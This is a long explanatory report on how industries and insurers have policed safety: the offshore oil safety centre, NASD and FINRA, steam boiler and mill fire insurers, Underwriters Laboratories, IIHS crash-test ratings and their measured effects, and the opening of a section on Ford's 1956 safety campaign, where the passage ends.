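On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest offshore oil spill in US history. There had been warning signs inside the companies. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran note that in a survey some weeks earlier of crew members at Transocean, the rig's owner, about 46 percent felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

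Bill Reilly, co-chair of the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, said the commission might suggest a body like the nuclear industry's INPO for the oil industry, in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, August 2010). Michael Morris, who chaired a power company that owned a nuclear plant, thought such a body would have spread lessons about well pressure long before the accident.

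In its final report in January 2011, the commission called on the industry to create a safety institute to set and enforce standards of excellence. It wanted the institute to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), because the API was also the industry's chief lobbyist. Later that year the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside the API.

The Center does some of what INPO does. Its members share lessons from incidents, and outside firms audit their safety management systems. The Center is part of a lobbying organisation, yet it also accredits the auditors that federal rules require offshore operators to use.

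But the Center has no equivalent of INPO's annual meeting on plant grades. It pools its members' safety figures before publishing them, so readers can't tell which companies are doing badly. An oil company can also drill without joining the Center, whereas every nuclear utility belongs to INPO.

Some of these differences come from the business itself. Oil companies bid against one another for drilling rights and guard their methods, whereas nuclear utilities in 1979 seldom competed. A single well can also involve an operator, a rig owner and several contractors, each of which can blame the others. The Center's effect on accidents is hard to judge because the government began requiring safety management systems offshore at about the same time.

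### Brokers under a federal supervisor

American stockbrokers have policed themselves for longer than any of these industries, and with more legal power. The Maloney Act of 1938 let brokers who traded outside the stock exchanges form associations to write rules for their members and punish those who broke them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, would supervise them. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered under the act in 1939 and was the only general association of brokers to do so.

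NASD failed badly in the 1990s even though it had the powers that Responsible Care lacked. It could fine and expel brokers, and from 1983 almost every firm that dealt in securities with the public outside the exchanges had to belong to it.

The trouble was on Nasdaq, a stock market that NASD had created in 1971 and owned. Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would lose at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap were one eighth. After newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the largest stocks suddenly began to use odd eighths.

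In August 1996 the SEC censured NASD for failing to enforce its own rules adequately and to properly pursue signs of the pricing practice. It also found that the dealers had too much influence over how NASD regulated them. NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement. Two academics had raised the alarm using price data, although the SEC had supervised NASD for more than half a century.

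The reforms reduced the dealers' control. NASD moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary in 1996 and gave people from outside the industry a larger say. In 1997 the SEC began requiring dealers to display customers' orders that offered better prices than their own, and a later study by Christie, Schultz and colleagues found that the gap between buying and selling prices fell by about 30 percent. NASD sold its stake in Nasdaq over the following years. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), whose board has more public members than industry members.

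FINRA's record is mixed. A review commissioned by its own board found that between 2003 and 2005 its staff received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford, who was running a fraud of about $7 billion. The staff did not stop him, partly because they doubted they had authority over his products. The SEC, the federal agency that supervises FINRA, had also suspected Stanford for years without stopping him.

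FINRA is much more open than INPO about individual offenders. Anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary history on its website. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used this data in a 2019 study and found that about 7 percent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Many offenders clearly stay in business despite publicity and punishment. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who lost them found another job in the industry within a year.

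Even the power to expel has become less certain. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC could review the decision. The court was concerned that a private body could put a company out of business without the government's agreement.

FINRA, which some people now propose as a model for AI, protects investors from fraud and unfair dealing rather than physical harm. Its job is easier than policing safety at a nuclear or chemical plant, which can be run badly for years without visible signs. Brokers leave a record of every trade, and customers who lose money complain, so FINRA regularly gets evidence of which firms behave badly. Investors' losses, unlike the deaths at Bhopal, can also be at least partly repaid. The Nasdaq dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits over the price quotes.

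## How did insurers come to write safety rules?

Chemical companies usually faced no penalty for ignoring Responsible Care's codes, but insurers have to pay when a careless customer has an accident. In the nineteenth century, this led some American insurers to inspect their customers' property and tell them how to run it. They started with textile mills, which often burned, and steam boilers, which often exploded.

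### Steam boilers

In the 1850s a boiler exploded somewhere in the United States almost every four days, according to Munich Re's *The history of HSB*. Many factory owners assumed that nothing could be done. A club of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, disagreed, and proposed selling inspection and insurance together. The insurance would encourage owners to accept inspections, and the company would want those inspections to be thorough because it would pay for damage from any defect the inspector missed. Members of the club helped found the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866.

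Boiler insurers spent about half of all premiums on inspection, Fitch reported in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* for the business's fiftieth anniversary. Between 1906 and 1915 inspectors found 1,685,920 defects, a little over 10 percent of them dangerous. In 1915 alone they found 40 boilers with no pressure gauge.

The inspectors were finding real dangers, but it is harder to say how many explosions they prevented. Hartford counted 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. That is more explosions than in a typical year of the 1850s, but the country had many more boilers by then. Fitch said that inspection reduced insurers' losses, but he did not compare insured boilers with uninsured ones. He did say that the railroads mostly left their locomotive boilers uninsured and had a very bad accident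 record. Explosions seemed to fall after a federal commission began to regulate how railroads designed and inspected these boilers, so government inspection may have worked where insurers were absent.

Hartford also drew up design standards for boilers in 1888, and the boiler makers' trade association adopted them a year later under another name (Brennan, *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*).

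On 20 March 1905 a boiler built in 1891, two years after the boiler makers adopted those standards, exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. Hartford's inspector had examined the boiler less than three months earlier and pronounced it safe. Its steel plates overlapped at the seams, and a crack had apparently grown inside the overlap, where nobody could see it. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in Hartford's magazine *The Locomotive*, argued that no known test could have found the crack. Hartford had an interest in that conclusion, but two state inspectors agreed with it at the inquest. The district attorney said that the person morally responsible was whoever devised this type of boiler.

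More careful inspection could not fix a bad design, so Massachusetts regulated boilers by law. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) says in *140 Years and Counting* that the state set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. As other states passed their own boiler laws, manufacturers had to satisfy each of them. An advocate of uniform laws recalled seeing a boiler with 22 different stamps on it, according to Brennan.

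In 1911 Edward Meier, president of both ASME and a boiler company, proposed a single national boiler code. The committee that wrote it included two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer and two professors, but only one insurance engineer. Some manufacturers and railroad managers fought the code. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports that one Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. The first edition of the code appeared in 1914, and parts of it are now law in 49 of the 50 states, according to ASME. Insurers had written the early specifications and trained many of the inspectors, but it took manufacturers, engineers and state governments to produce a rule that every boiler maker had to follow.

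### Mill owners who insured one another

Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, fitted his mill with a fire pump, heavy, slow-burning timbers and a wall around the room where fires most often began. His insurer refused to lower his premium, so in 1835 he and other mill owners founded a mutual, a company owned by its policyholders, according to *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*. It accepted only well-protected factories and returned unspent premiums to its members. Similar companies followed and became known as the factory mutuals. FM, now a large insurer, traces its origins to them in *Our history*.

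The factory mutuals were partly producers and partly outsiders. Their members ran the mills that caught fire, but each member also paid for fires at other members' mills, much as nuclear utilities now do through their insurer NEIL.

Edward Atkinson, who became president of the Boston mutual in 1878, described in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (1900) how he tabulated the causes of nearly 30 years of fires. Many had started with broken lanterns. He could not find one safe lantern in any of the mills, and it took five years to develop a good cheap one. Other fires began when rags soaked in animal oil ignited by themselves. Several roofs had burned because rats built nests of oily waste behind the boards. The mutuals found that mixing one part mineral oil with two parts lard oil prevented this spontaneous ignition.

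Atkinson cancelled the insurance of mills that would not meet his standards and had the rest inspected every three months. Around 1880 he told the other mutuals that they had to require automatic sprinklers, whatever the cost. Two of his colleagues flatly opposed the idea. The work took twenty years, with half of it done in the first ten.

By 1900 the mutuals insured about $1 billion of property, and since 1850 none of them had needed to ask members for extra money to cover losses. Some of this success came from choosing good members, since a company that turns away dangerous mills will have fewer fires even if its inspections achieve nothing. Atkinson did not compare his members with similar mills outside the mutuals. He also admitted that the system could not safely cover crowded city districts, where a careful owner might have a dangerous neighbour.

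### Price competition and city fires

Insurers in the cities had trouble charging enough for any risk, let alone more for a dangerous building. In a history of American fire insurance, Dalit Baranoff explains that competition pushed companies to base premiums on their recent losses. This left them with too little money to cover a fire that destroyed a whole district. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted 68 of the roughly 200 insurers doing business there, and the city's policyholders recovered only about 40 percent of what they were owed.

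The insurers' national association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, twice tried and failed to make companies charge uniform rates. In 1877 it turned to fire prevention and statistics instead. Local groups of insurance agents had more success setting prices in the 1880s. Once they had agreed on minimum rates, some could charge an owner extra for a missing fire door without losing the customer to a cheaper rival.

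Customers saw insurers' joint rate-setting as a price-fixing cartel, and 19 states had passed laws against it by 1906. The laws had limited effect because insurers set up private bureaus that issued "advisory" rates. Still, premiums that rewarded safety depended on joint rate-setting, which many states were trying to abolish.

### William Merrill's laboratory

Electricity created a hazard that few insurers understood. William Merrill, a young electrical engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked as an inspector for Boston's fire insurers and urged them to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but they refused.

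His chance came with the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. The organisers ran miles of wiring through buildings covered in plaster and jute, and the insurers considered refusing to cover the fair. They brought in Merrill to inspect the wiring and agreed to insure the fair partly because of his work, according to Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016). The fair avoided a major electrical fire, but 12 firefighters died in a fire at its cold storage building, which had a badly designed smokestack.

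In 1894 Merrill opened a laboratory above a Chicago fire patrol station. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* says he had two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' organisations. Some electrical manufacturers also backed him, so the laboratory had a few ties to producers from the start. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901.

The first test, on 24 March 1894, was of asbestos paper, which Merrill found was fireproof but no good as an electrical insulator. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that its work helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools, and argues that the material saved many lives from fire before its dangers became clear. Fire insurers paid for burned buildings and not for lung disease decades later, so they had little financial reason to ask what breathing asbestos did to people.

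### How the label worked

A manufacturer that wanted UL's approval sent in samples, and UL's engineers tried to make them fail. They burned roofing, dropped heated safes and crashed car bumpers. In 1916 the average test took a month, and about half of the products passed. A council of outside experts, many of them from insurance companies, had to approve the findings.

After testing many similar products, UL wrote a minimum standard for each type. Manufacturers could read the standard before designing a product, and a product that failed could often pass after small changes. UL would not act as a paid consultant on those changes.

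UL introduced its label in 1906. A manufacturer might send a carefully made sample and then cut corners in production, so UL also sent inspectors to the factory. They worked from a handbook written for that product, examined the first batch and came back regularly. UL tested every section of fire hose. By the early 1920s its inspectors were visiting thousands of factories from offices in 68 cities. UL issued 50 million labels a year in 1915 and 50 million a month in 1923.

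UL could withhold its label but could not stop anyone from selling a product, so its influence depended on other organisations. It sent its favourable results to insurers, who could charge more for a building with unapproved equipment or refuse to cover it. The National Fire Protection Association used UL's findings in its model codes, which many cities and states made law. Electrical inspectors relied on the label because they could not test every switch themselves. Many large shops also began asking for UL's mark or an equivalent, partly to protect themselves if a product injured someone. A manufacturer could often ignore UL without breaking the law but would struggle to sell its goods.

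UL's authorised history credits the organisation with preventing "untold thousands" of injuries and deaths. The label probably saved lives, because it kept many products that failed basic tests out of insured buildings. But building methods and firefighting improved over the same years, so we can't infer from the label's spread how much of the fall in fire risk was due to UL.

### From insurers' money to manufacturers' fees

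The National Board of Fire Underwriters soon began to support Merrill's laboratory, which completed 75 tests in 1895 on a budget of $3,000. The National Board later helped pay for the laboratory's fireproof headquarters. By 1916 manufacturers were paying for tests, whether their products passed or failed. In 1917 UL separated its finances from the National Board's and came to depend on these fees.

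The National Board and UL both had reasons to separate. An official at the Board worried that manufacturers would drag it into lawsuits over UL's decisions. Merrill wanted UL to be independent of what some outsiders saw as the insurers' agenda, and he complained that press notices exaggerated how much the insurers contributed.

The fees let UL grow far beyond what insurers would have paid for, but they also made it depend for income on the companies it judged. Its testing business, now called UL Solutions, went public in 2024, and a non-profit organisation kept a majority stake.

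### Hoverboards and e-bikes

In late 2015, hoverboards, which are two-wheeled electric boards, began to catch fire. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission received reports of 52 fires in 24 states between 1 December 2015 and 17 February 2016. Amazon and other shops withdrew many models. UL issued a standard for the board's whole electrical system, including its battery and charger, and in February 2016 the Commission warned companies that it would treat boards that did not meet the standard as dangerous. UL and its partners had taken decades to build similar pressure to meet safety standards for electrical goods. For hoverboards it took only a few months, and most of the pressure came from shops and the Commission, with little visible help from insurers.

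New York City had a longer fight with the batteries in electric bikes and scooters, which many of its delivery workers depend on. A damaged or badly made lithium-ion battery can burst into flames while it charges in an apartment hallway, blocking the way out. In March 2023 the city adopted a law that bans the sale or rental of these bikes, scooters and batteries unless an accredited laboratory has certified them to the relevant UL standard. It took effect that September. The city's fire department reported these totals for fires caused by lithium-ion batteries:

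| Year | Fires | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 104 | 4 |
| 2022 | 220 | 6 |
| 2023 | 268 | 18 |
| 2024 | 277 | 6 |

Deaths fell by two thirds in the first full year of the law, but the number of fires rose slightly. The law applied to new sales and rentals, so people could keep using the uncertified batteries they already owned. The growth in fires had also slowed before the law could have had much effect. Yearly changes in deaths are a poor guide to the law's effect because a single fire can kill several people. The city was also inspecting bike shops and warning residents about charging. The law may have stopped the problem from getting worse, but these figures do not prove that it did.

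Insurance probably had little influence on the safety of these batteries. A delivery worker who buys a cheap battery online seldom has an insurer who asks about it, and the worker's neighbours bear much of the risk.

### When does insurance reduce harm?

Insurers can reduce losses by charging careful customers less, leaving customers to pay part of each loss, inspecting them, or refusing to cover them. They can also pay for research, as the factory mutuals did with lanterns, or lobby for stricter laws. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, add that insurers influence behaviour through how they write contracts and handle claims.

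But insurance also creates moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. A mill owner with full fire insurance has less reason to replace a bad lantern. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes. This can happen only if firms would otherwise take too little care, for a reason the insurer can correct.

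One such reason is that a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would cost other people $1 billion. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $500,000. A precaution that costs $2 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $5 million of expected damage but save the company just $250,000, so the company has no financial reason to take it. If the law required the company to insure the full $1 billion, taking the precaution would lower an accurate premium by about $5 million a year, which is more than the precaution costs.

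The law has to require the insurance, because the company gains little by insuring against damage it could never pay for. The insurer must also be able to see whether the company has taken the precaution, because otherwise it will charge the same premium either way.

There is some evidence that such requirements work. In a 2019 study that Trout cites, the economist Judson Boomhower examined a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post a bond or other financial guarantee against environmental damage. About 6 percent of producers left the business, mostly small firms with poor environmental records. Pollution problems declined, partly because bad operators had left rather than changed their practices.

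Trout expects insurance to do less to prevent injuries when a product harms its own buyers, because customers already avoid products they know to be dangerous. He makes an exception where buyers cannot judge safety and an insurer can vouch for the product. UL's label fits that exception, since few people can tell a safe plug from a dangerous one by looking.

In an article for the Cato Institute, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue for relying more on insurers, because government regulators generally have no better information than others and are not paid according to their results. An insurer collects detailed data on accidents and loses money if it misjudges them. Hartford's record supports this argument, since it was inspecting boilers and writing standards decades before Massachusetts had its Board of Boiler Rules.

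The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz accept that insurers try to limit moral hazard but doubt that they often do much more. Trout summarises the failures that sceptics point to. Some insurers charge too little to win customers, and some fail to cooperate with one another. Others encourage customers to tick boxes or conceal information that could be used against them in court. City fire insurers undercharged and failed to cooperate for much of the nineteenth century.

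An insurer may not want the danger to shrink too far, because people who feel safe buy less insurance. *The Dark Side of Insurance* gives the example of cyber insurers that pay ransoms to hackers. These payments help fund further attacks and increase demand for insurance.

The history of boilers does not settle the argument. Some owners wanted expert inspections even without insurance. An association founded in Manchester, England, in 1855 to inspect members' boilers did not cover losses at first, as Fitch notes. Hartford's customers may likewise have been paying partly for good engineering advice, which could have made their boilers safer even without an insurer's money at stake.

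## How did insurers' crash tests change cars?

Boiler insurers could inspect the factories they insured. Car insurers have a harder job because their customers are drivers, and carmakers, not drivers, control how a car crumples in a crash. American car insurers got around this by jointly paying for a laboratory that crashes new cars and publishes the results.

The laboratory belongs to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). According to IIHS's *Who we are*, three insurers' associations founded the institute in 1959 to support other people's work on road safety. William Haddon, a physician who had been the first federal highway safety chief, became its president in 1969 and oversaw its change into a research organisation. The institute opened its own test centre in Virginia in 1992 and began grading cars in 1995.

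More than 100 insurers now fund IIHS. They write 94 percent of US private car liability premiums, and each contributes in proportion to its premiums, according to IIHS's *Membership*. An insurer that stayed out would still benefit from safer cars, so free riding could have left the institute short of money. IIHS may have survived because the cost to each insurer is small. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) puts the insurers' total contributions over the years at $600 million.

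IIHS can buy any car sold to the public from a dealer and crash it without the carmaker's permission. A manufacturer that disliked Underwriters Laboratories, by contrast, could refuse to send in a sample.

### The tests

IIHS grades cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its first test, in 1995, a car travelling at 40 mph hit a barrier with only the driver's-side 40 percent of its front. This "moderate overlap" test imitates a head-on collision between two similar cars that are slightly out of line. It is harder on the structure than hitting a wall squarely, because less of the car's front absorbs the energy.

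Once nearly all cars did well in the tests, IIHS researchers studied the frontal crashes that still killed or badly injured people in good-rated cars. About a quarter were "small overlap" crashes, in which the front corner hits a tree, a pole or another vehicle. Such a crash can miss the strong beams that run lengthwise behind the bumper, so the area around the driver takes most of the force.

Sherwood, Mueller and colleagues ran 16 crashes with three midsize models to find a suitable test (*Development of a frontal small overlap crashworthiness evaluation test*, 2013). One model did best in every type of small overlap crash they tried, which suggested that a design that did well in one such test would do well in others. In the test IIHS introduced in 2012, a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with 25 percent of its width. A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat. Engineers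 grade the car on how far its structure intrudes into the driver's space, what the dummy's sensors record, and how well the belt and airbags control the dummy's movement.

IIHS had also added a side test in 2003, in which a 3,300-pound barrier shaped like the front of an SUV or pickup hit the driver's side at 31 mph.

Cars' grades improved after each test began. The side figures below come from Teoh and Lund's *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, and the small overlap figures come from IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

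| Test | Introduced | Early grades | Later grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap | 1995 | About half marginal or poor | Virtually all good since the 2013 model year |
| Side | 2003 | 17 percent good | Every vehicle tested in 2010 good |
| Small overlap, driver's side | 2012 | About 10 percent good, 40 percent poor | Virtually all good by 2023 |

### Why carmakers responded

IIHS cannot fine a carmaker or order a recall, so it relies on publicity. In 2012 the Volvo S60 was one of only two midsize luxury cars rated good in the first small overlap tests. Volvo dealers reported selling 41 percent more S60s in the week after the results than in the week before, according to IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013). Sales of the Subaru Forester rose 14 percent after it was rated good, while sales of the Jeep Patriot, which was rated poor, fell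 2 percent. Dealers reported these figures themselves, and a one-week jump may not last.

*Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) provides better evidence. IIHS gives the best-performing cars a Top Safety Pick award and changes the requirements most years, so a car can gain or lose the award even if its test results stay the same. Duong and Scott used these changes to separate the award's effect from the car's other qualities. In Texas registrations from 2014 to 2019, an award raised demand for a model by about 11 percent. Some of that increase probably came from extra advertising by dealers and manufacturers, but a carmaker deciding whether to strengthen a car cares about the total.

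IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that thirteen manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by mid-2016 in response to the small overlap test, and that nearly three quarters of those vehicles then earned a good grade. Carmakers make most such improvements when they redesign a model, which happens about every five years. Liu, Ranjan and Shiller found in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (2020) that 14 percent of newly redesigned models gained an award they had not had the year before, compared with 3 percent of other models.

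A grade that every car earns no longer helps a buyer choose, so IIHS keeps making its tests harder. It has introduced a faster side test with a heavier barrier and added a second dummy, in the back seat, to the moderate overlap test. It also grades headlights. The headlights on Kia's redesigned 2027 Telluride improved from marginal to good, which helped the car win IIHS's highest award, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Two New Rides Earn Safety Awards* (2026).

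Pressure from buyers works best against dangers that buyers themselves face. A heavier car protects its own occupants but endangers people in other cars. Duong and Scott estimated that an extra 1,000 pounds in one car raises the risk of death in the other by about 31 percent of the average risk. The frontal grades don't account for weight, because hitting a fixed barrier is like hitting a car of equal weight. Duong and Scott argue that this is useful, since rewarding weight would encourage people to buy ever heavier cars. Pedestrians also have no part in the sale, and more than 7,000 of them die on US roads each year, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). IIHS has partly dealt with this by making automatic braking for pedestrians a condition of its awards.

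### Do better grades mean fewer deaths?

In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) studied frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020. For each grade, they divided driver deaths by the number of drivers in police-recorded frontal crashes. They then adjusted for driver age and sex, vehicle type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash.

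Drivers of good-rated cars were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated cars. The reduction was 11 percent for acceptable cars, so moving from acceptable to good made almost no measurable difference. The 5 percent reduction for marginal cars was not statistically significant.

The 12 percent reduction is for all frontal crashes, because the federal data do not identify small overlap crashes. The reduction in those crashes is probably much larger. If they cause a quarter of driver deaths in frontal crashes of poor-rated cars, and a good rating helps in no other frontal crashes, a 12 percent reduction overall would mean that a good rating prevents nearly half of the deaths in small overlap crashes.

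However, people who buy good-rated cars may drive differently from other drivers. Dividing deaths by crashes accounts for careful drivers crashing less often, but they may also crash at lower speeds. Age and sex are poor measures of caution. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* notes that how and where people drive affects a model's death rate.

Liu and colleagues tried to measure this problem. Two cars whose measurements fall a millimetre either side of a cut-off are almost equally safe, but only one gets the better grade, and buyers rarely look up the measurements. If the better-rated car has a much lower death rate, it probably attracts safer drivers. They estimated that driving habits alone made drivers of award-winning cars about 22 percent less likely to die. That may be too high, since some awards also required equipment such as automatic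 braking, which could have prevented some of the deaths. The 22 percent is also based on deaths per vehicle, not per crash, so we can't simply subtract it from Teoh and Monfort's 12 percent. But it is large enough to make it uncertain how much of that 12 percent came from stronger cars.

Teoh and Monfort also worked for the institute whose test they were judging. That is less of a concern because their data on deaths and crashes come from federal databases that other researchers can use, and because the 12 percent result is modest.

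Teoh and Lund found a much larger difference for the side test. They studied crashes from 2000 to 2009 and included only models with standard head and torso side airbags, to avoid mistaking the benefit of airbags for the benefit of a better rating. Of every 100,000 drivers whose cars were hit on the driver's side, 347 died in poor-rated cars and 92 in good-rated ones. After adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, the risk of death was 70 percent lower in good-rated cars.

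Some of that difference may have little to do with side protection. People in cars with good side grades also died less often in other kinds of crash, and their death rate in rear impacts was 65 percent lower. Teoh and Lund suggested that a stronger structure helps in many crashes. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if careful drivers were more likely to choose cars with good grades.

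The measurements behind the grades are better evidence that the cars themselves became safer. Teoh and Arbelaez (2022), in *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests*, found that when the pillar between the front and back doors moved 10 centimetres less into the car, the driver's risk of dying was 30 percent lower. A cautious buyer can choose a car by its grade but is unlikely to choose one by how far a pillar moves. Because the two are related, cautious drivers could still explain part of the lower risk.

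Comparing two cars in the same collision is another way to reduce the differences between crashes. Farmer (2005) did this for the moderate overlap test in *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*. In head-on crashes between similar types of vehicle, the driver of the good-rated vehicle had 74 percent lower odds of dying than the driver of the poor-rated one. The sample was small, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 91 percent. When Farmer included other two-vehicle collisions, the reduction fell to 34 percent and was not statistically significant.

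### Strengthening one side of the car

IIHS ran its small overlap test on the driver's side because every car in a crash has a driver but many have no front passenger. In 2016 its engineers repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good driver's-side grades. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good grade. The Toyota RAV4's structure intruded up to 13 inches further than in the driver's-side test, and its door came open. The Nissan Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off.

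The RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on each side once engineers removed the bumper covers. Some other vehicles looked symmetrical but did worse on the passenger's side, possibly because the manufacturers had used stronger or thicker metal only on the driver's side.

IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that would let them improve more vehicles quickly, so they were not simply cheating. But four years after the test began, some still gave passengers much less protection than drivers, and buyers could not tell this from the published grade.

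The RAV4 had no such gap in the moderate overlap test. Many carmakers sell the same models around the world, and countries that drive on the left run that test on the opposite side of the car. No other organisation ran the small overlap test in 2016, so carmakers had less reason to strengthen both sides for it.

IIHS began grading the passenger's side in 2017 and required a good or acceptable grade for its highest 2018 award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good grade, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017), though they are only roughly comparable to the SUVs, a different class of car. IIHS also let carmakers submit videos and data from their own passenger-side tests, which it occasionally checked. This let IIHS grade more cars than it had time to crash, but those grades depended partly on the carmakers' honesty.

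IIHS could also have chosen the side at random in its small overlap test, and Mays reported for Cars.com that it had considered this. It chose the side at random in its roof strength test, so carmakers had to reinforce both.

Liu and colleagues found a subtler form of designing to the test. On some side-impact measurements, many cars fell just inside the cut-off for a better grade. Teoh and Arbelaez's results suggest that improvements beyond the cut-off would save lives, but carmakers get no public credit for them. Liu and colleagues proposed a continuous safety score instead. In their simulation, deaths fell by 7.4 percent as buyers switched to safer cars, or by 5.2 percent once carmakers adjusted their prices. The simulation held car designs fixed, so it could not show whether carmakers would put more or less effort into safety.

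### Government and European stars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates car safety, has run its own crash tests for consumers since 1978 and now gives cars up to five stars. Its frontal test uses the full width of the car. By 2019, 98 percent of the vehicles it tested earned four or five stars (Kulisch, 2019). The National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* called the stars a "participation trophy". NHTSA (2025) postponed an update that included pedestrian protection from the 2026 to the 2027 model year, after a carmakers' group complained that the agency had not published its pedestrian test procedures (Claims Journal, 2025). Europe's programme, Euro NCAP, published its first results in 1997. Governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers support it, and its overall star rating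 includes pedestrian protection. Although its government backing makes it closer to NHTSA, it regularly raises its requirements, as IIHS does.

### Ratings or regulation?

Federal standards, which followed a 1966 law, set a minimum for every new car, and ratings encourage carmakers to exceed it. Standards and ratings have often encouraged the same changes at about the same time. The federal rule that led carmakers to fit side airbags became final in 2007, four years after the IIHS side test began. Insurers' research has also informed regulation. Their data showed that electronic stability control, which helps a driver avoid skidding, reduced collision losses by 15 to 17 percent, and the government later required it.

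Schumacher and colleagues estimated that improvements to cars in response to IIHS tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. They calculated how many more people would have died if the share of cars rated good had stayed where it was when each test began. For example, if 1,000 belted people die in side crashes in a year when 90 percent of cars are rated good, up from 20 percent, and a good-rated car cuts the risk of death by 47 percent, then about 1,570 would have died with the old mix of cars. The estimate for that year would be about 570 lives saved.

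The calculation credits IIHS with every improvement in the grades, including those carmakers would have made anyway because of a federal rule, a lawsuit or better engineering. Schumacher and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by leaving out cars without airbags or stability control once the relevant federal rules were final. Leaving out these cars changed the total only slightly, but it could not remove the effect of other improvements made in the same years. They also did not adjust for drivers' age or sex.

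NHTSA's researchers were more cautious about crediting ratings. They estimated that half a century of safety improvements saved 40,348 lives in 2019, about half of them through seat belts. They credited most of these to technologies linked to federal standards. They did not separately estimate the lives saved by the insurers' ratings, or by NHTSA's own ratings after the first few years, because they had already counted many of the same improvements to cars.

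Roof strength shows how a rating can add to a legal standard. A roof that only just met the federal requirement NHTSA published in 2009 would get a low grade of "marginal" from IIHS. To get a "good" grade, a roof had to withstand four times the vehicle's weight, and nearly all cars eventually did.

IIHS's effect is easiest to identify in the small overlap test, because carmakers rebuilt dozens of models to pass a test that no government required and no other organisation ran. But Schumacher and colleagues credit the driver's-side version with only about 3,600 of the 48,352 lives saved. They credit most of the rest to the moderate overlap and side tests, where the insurers' influence is harder to separate from the government's.

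## How did campaigners win the 1966 motor vehicle safety law, and what did it change?

Insurers' ratings encourage carmakers to exceed a legal minimum that did not exist before the late 1960s. Some states had laws on equipment such as lights and seat belts, but American carmakers otherwise decided how well a car should protect people in a crash. Ten years before Congress took that decision away from them, Ford tried to use safety to sell cars.

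### Ford's 1956 safety package

Ford's safety engineer, Alex Haynes, had come from the aircraft industry and began studying crash injuries in 1951. Ford compared 81 crashed cars that had seat belts with 81 similar cars that did not, and found about 60 percent less injury in the cars with belts. Ford introduced stronger door latches and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly when the driver hit it on its 1956 models. Buyers could add dashboard padding for $16, or padding and lap belts for $25. Ford spent a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget promoting safety, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the federal government.

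Chevrolet outsold Ford that season, and by March 1956 Ford was going back to advertising style and performance. Many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*.

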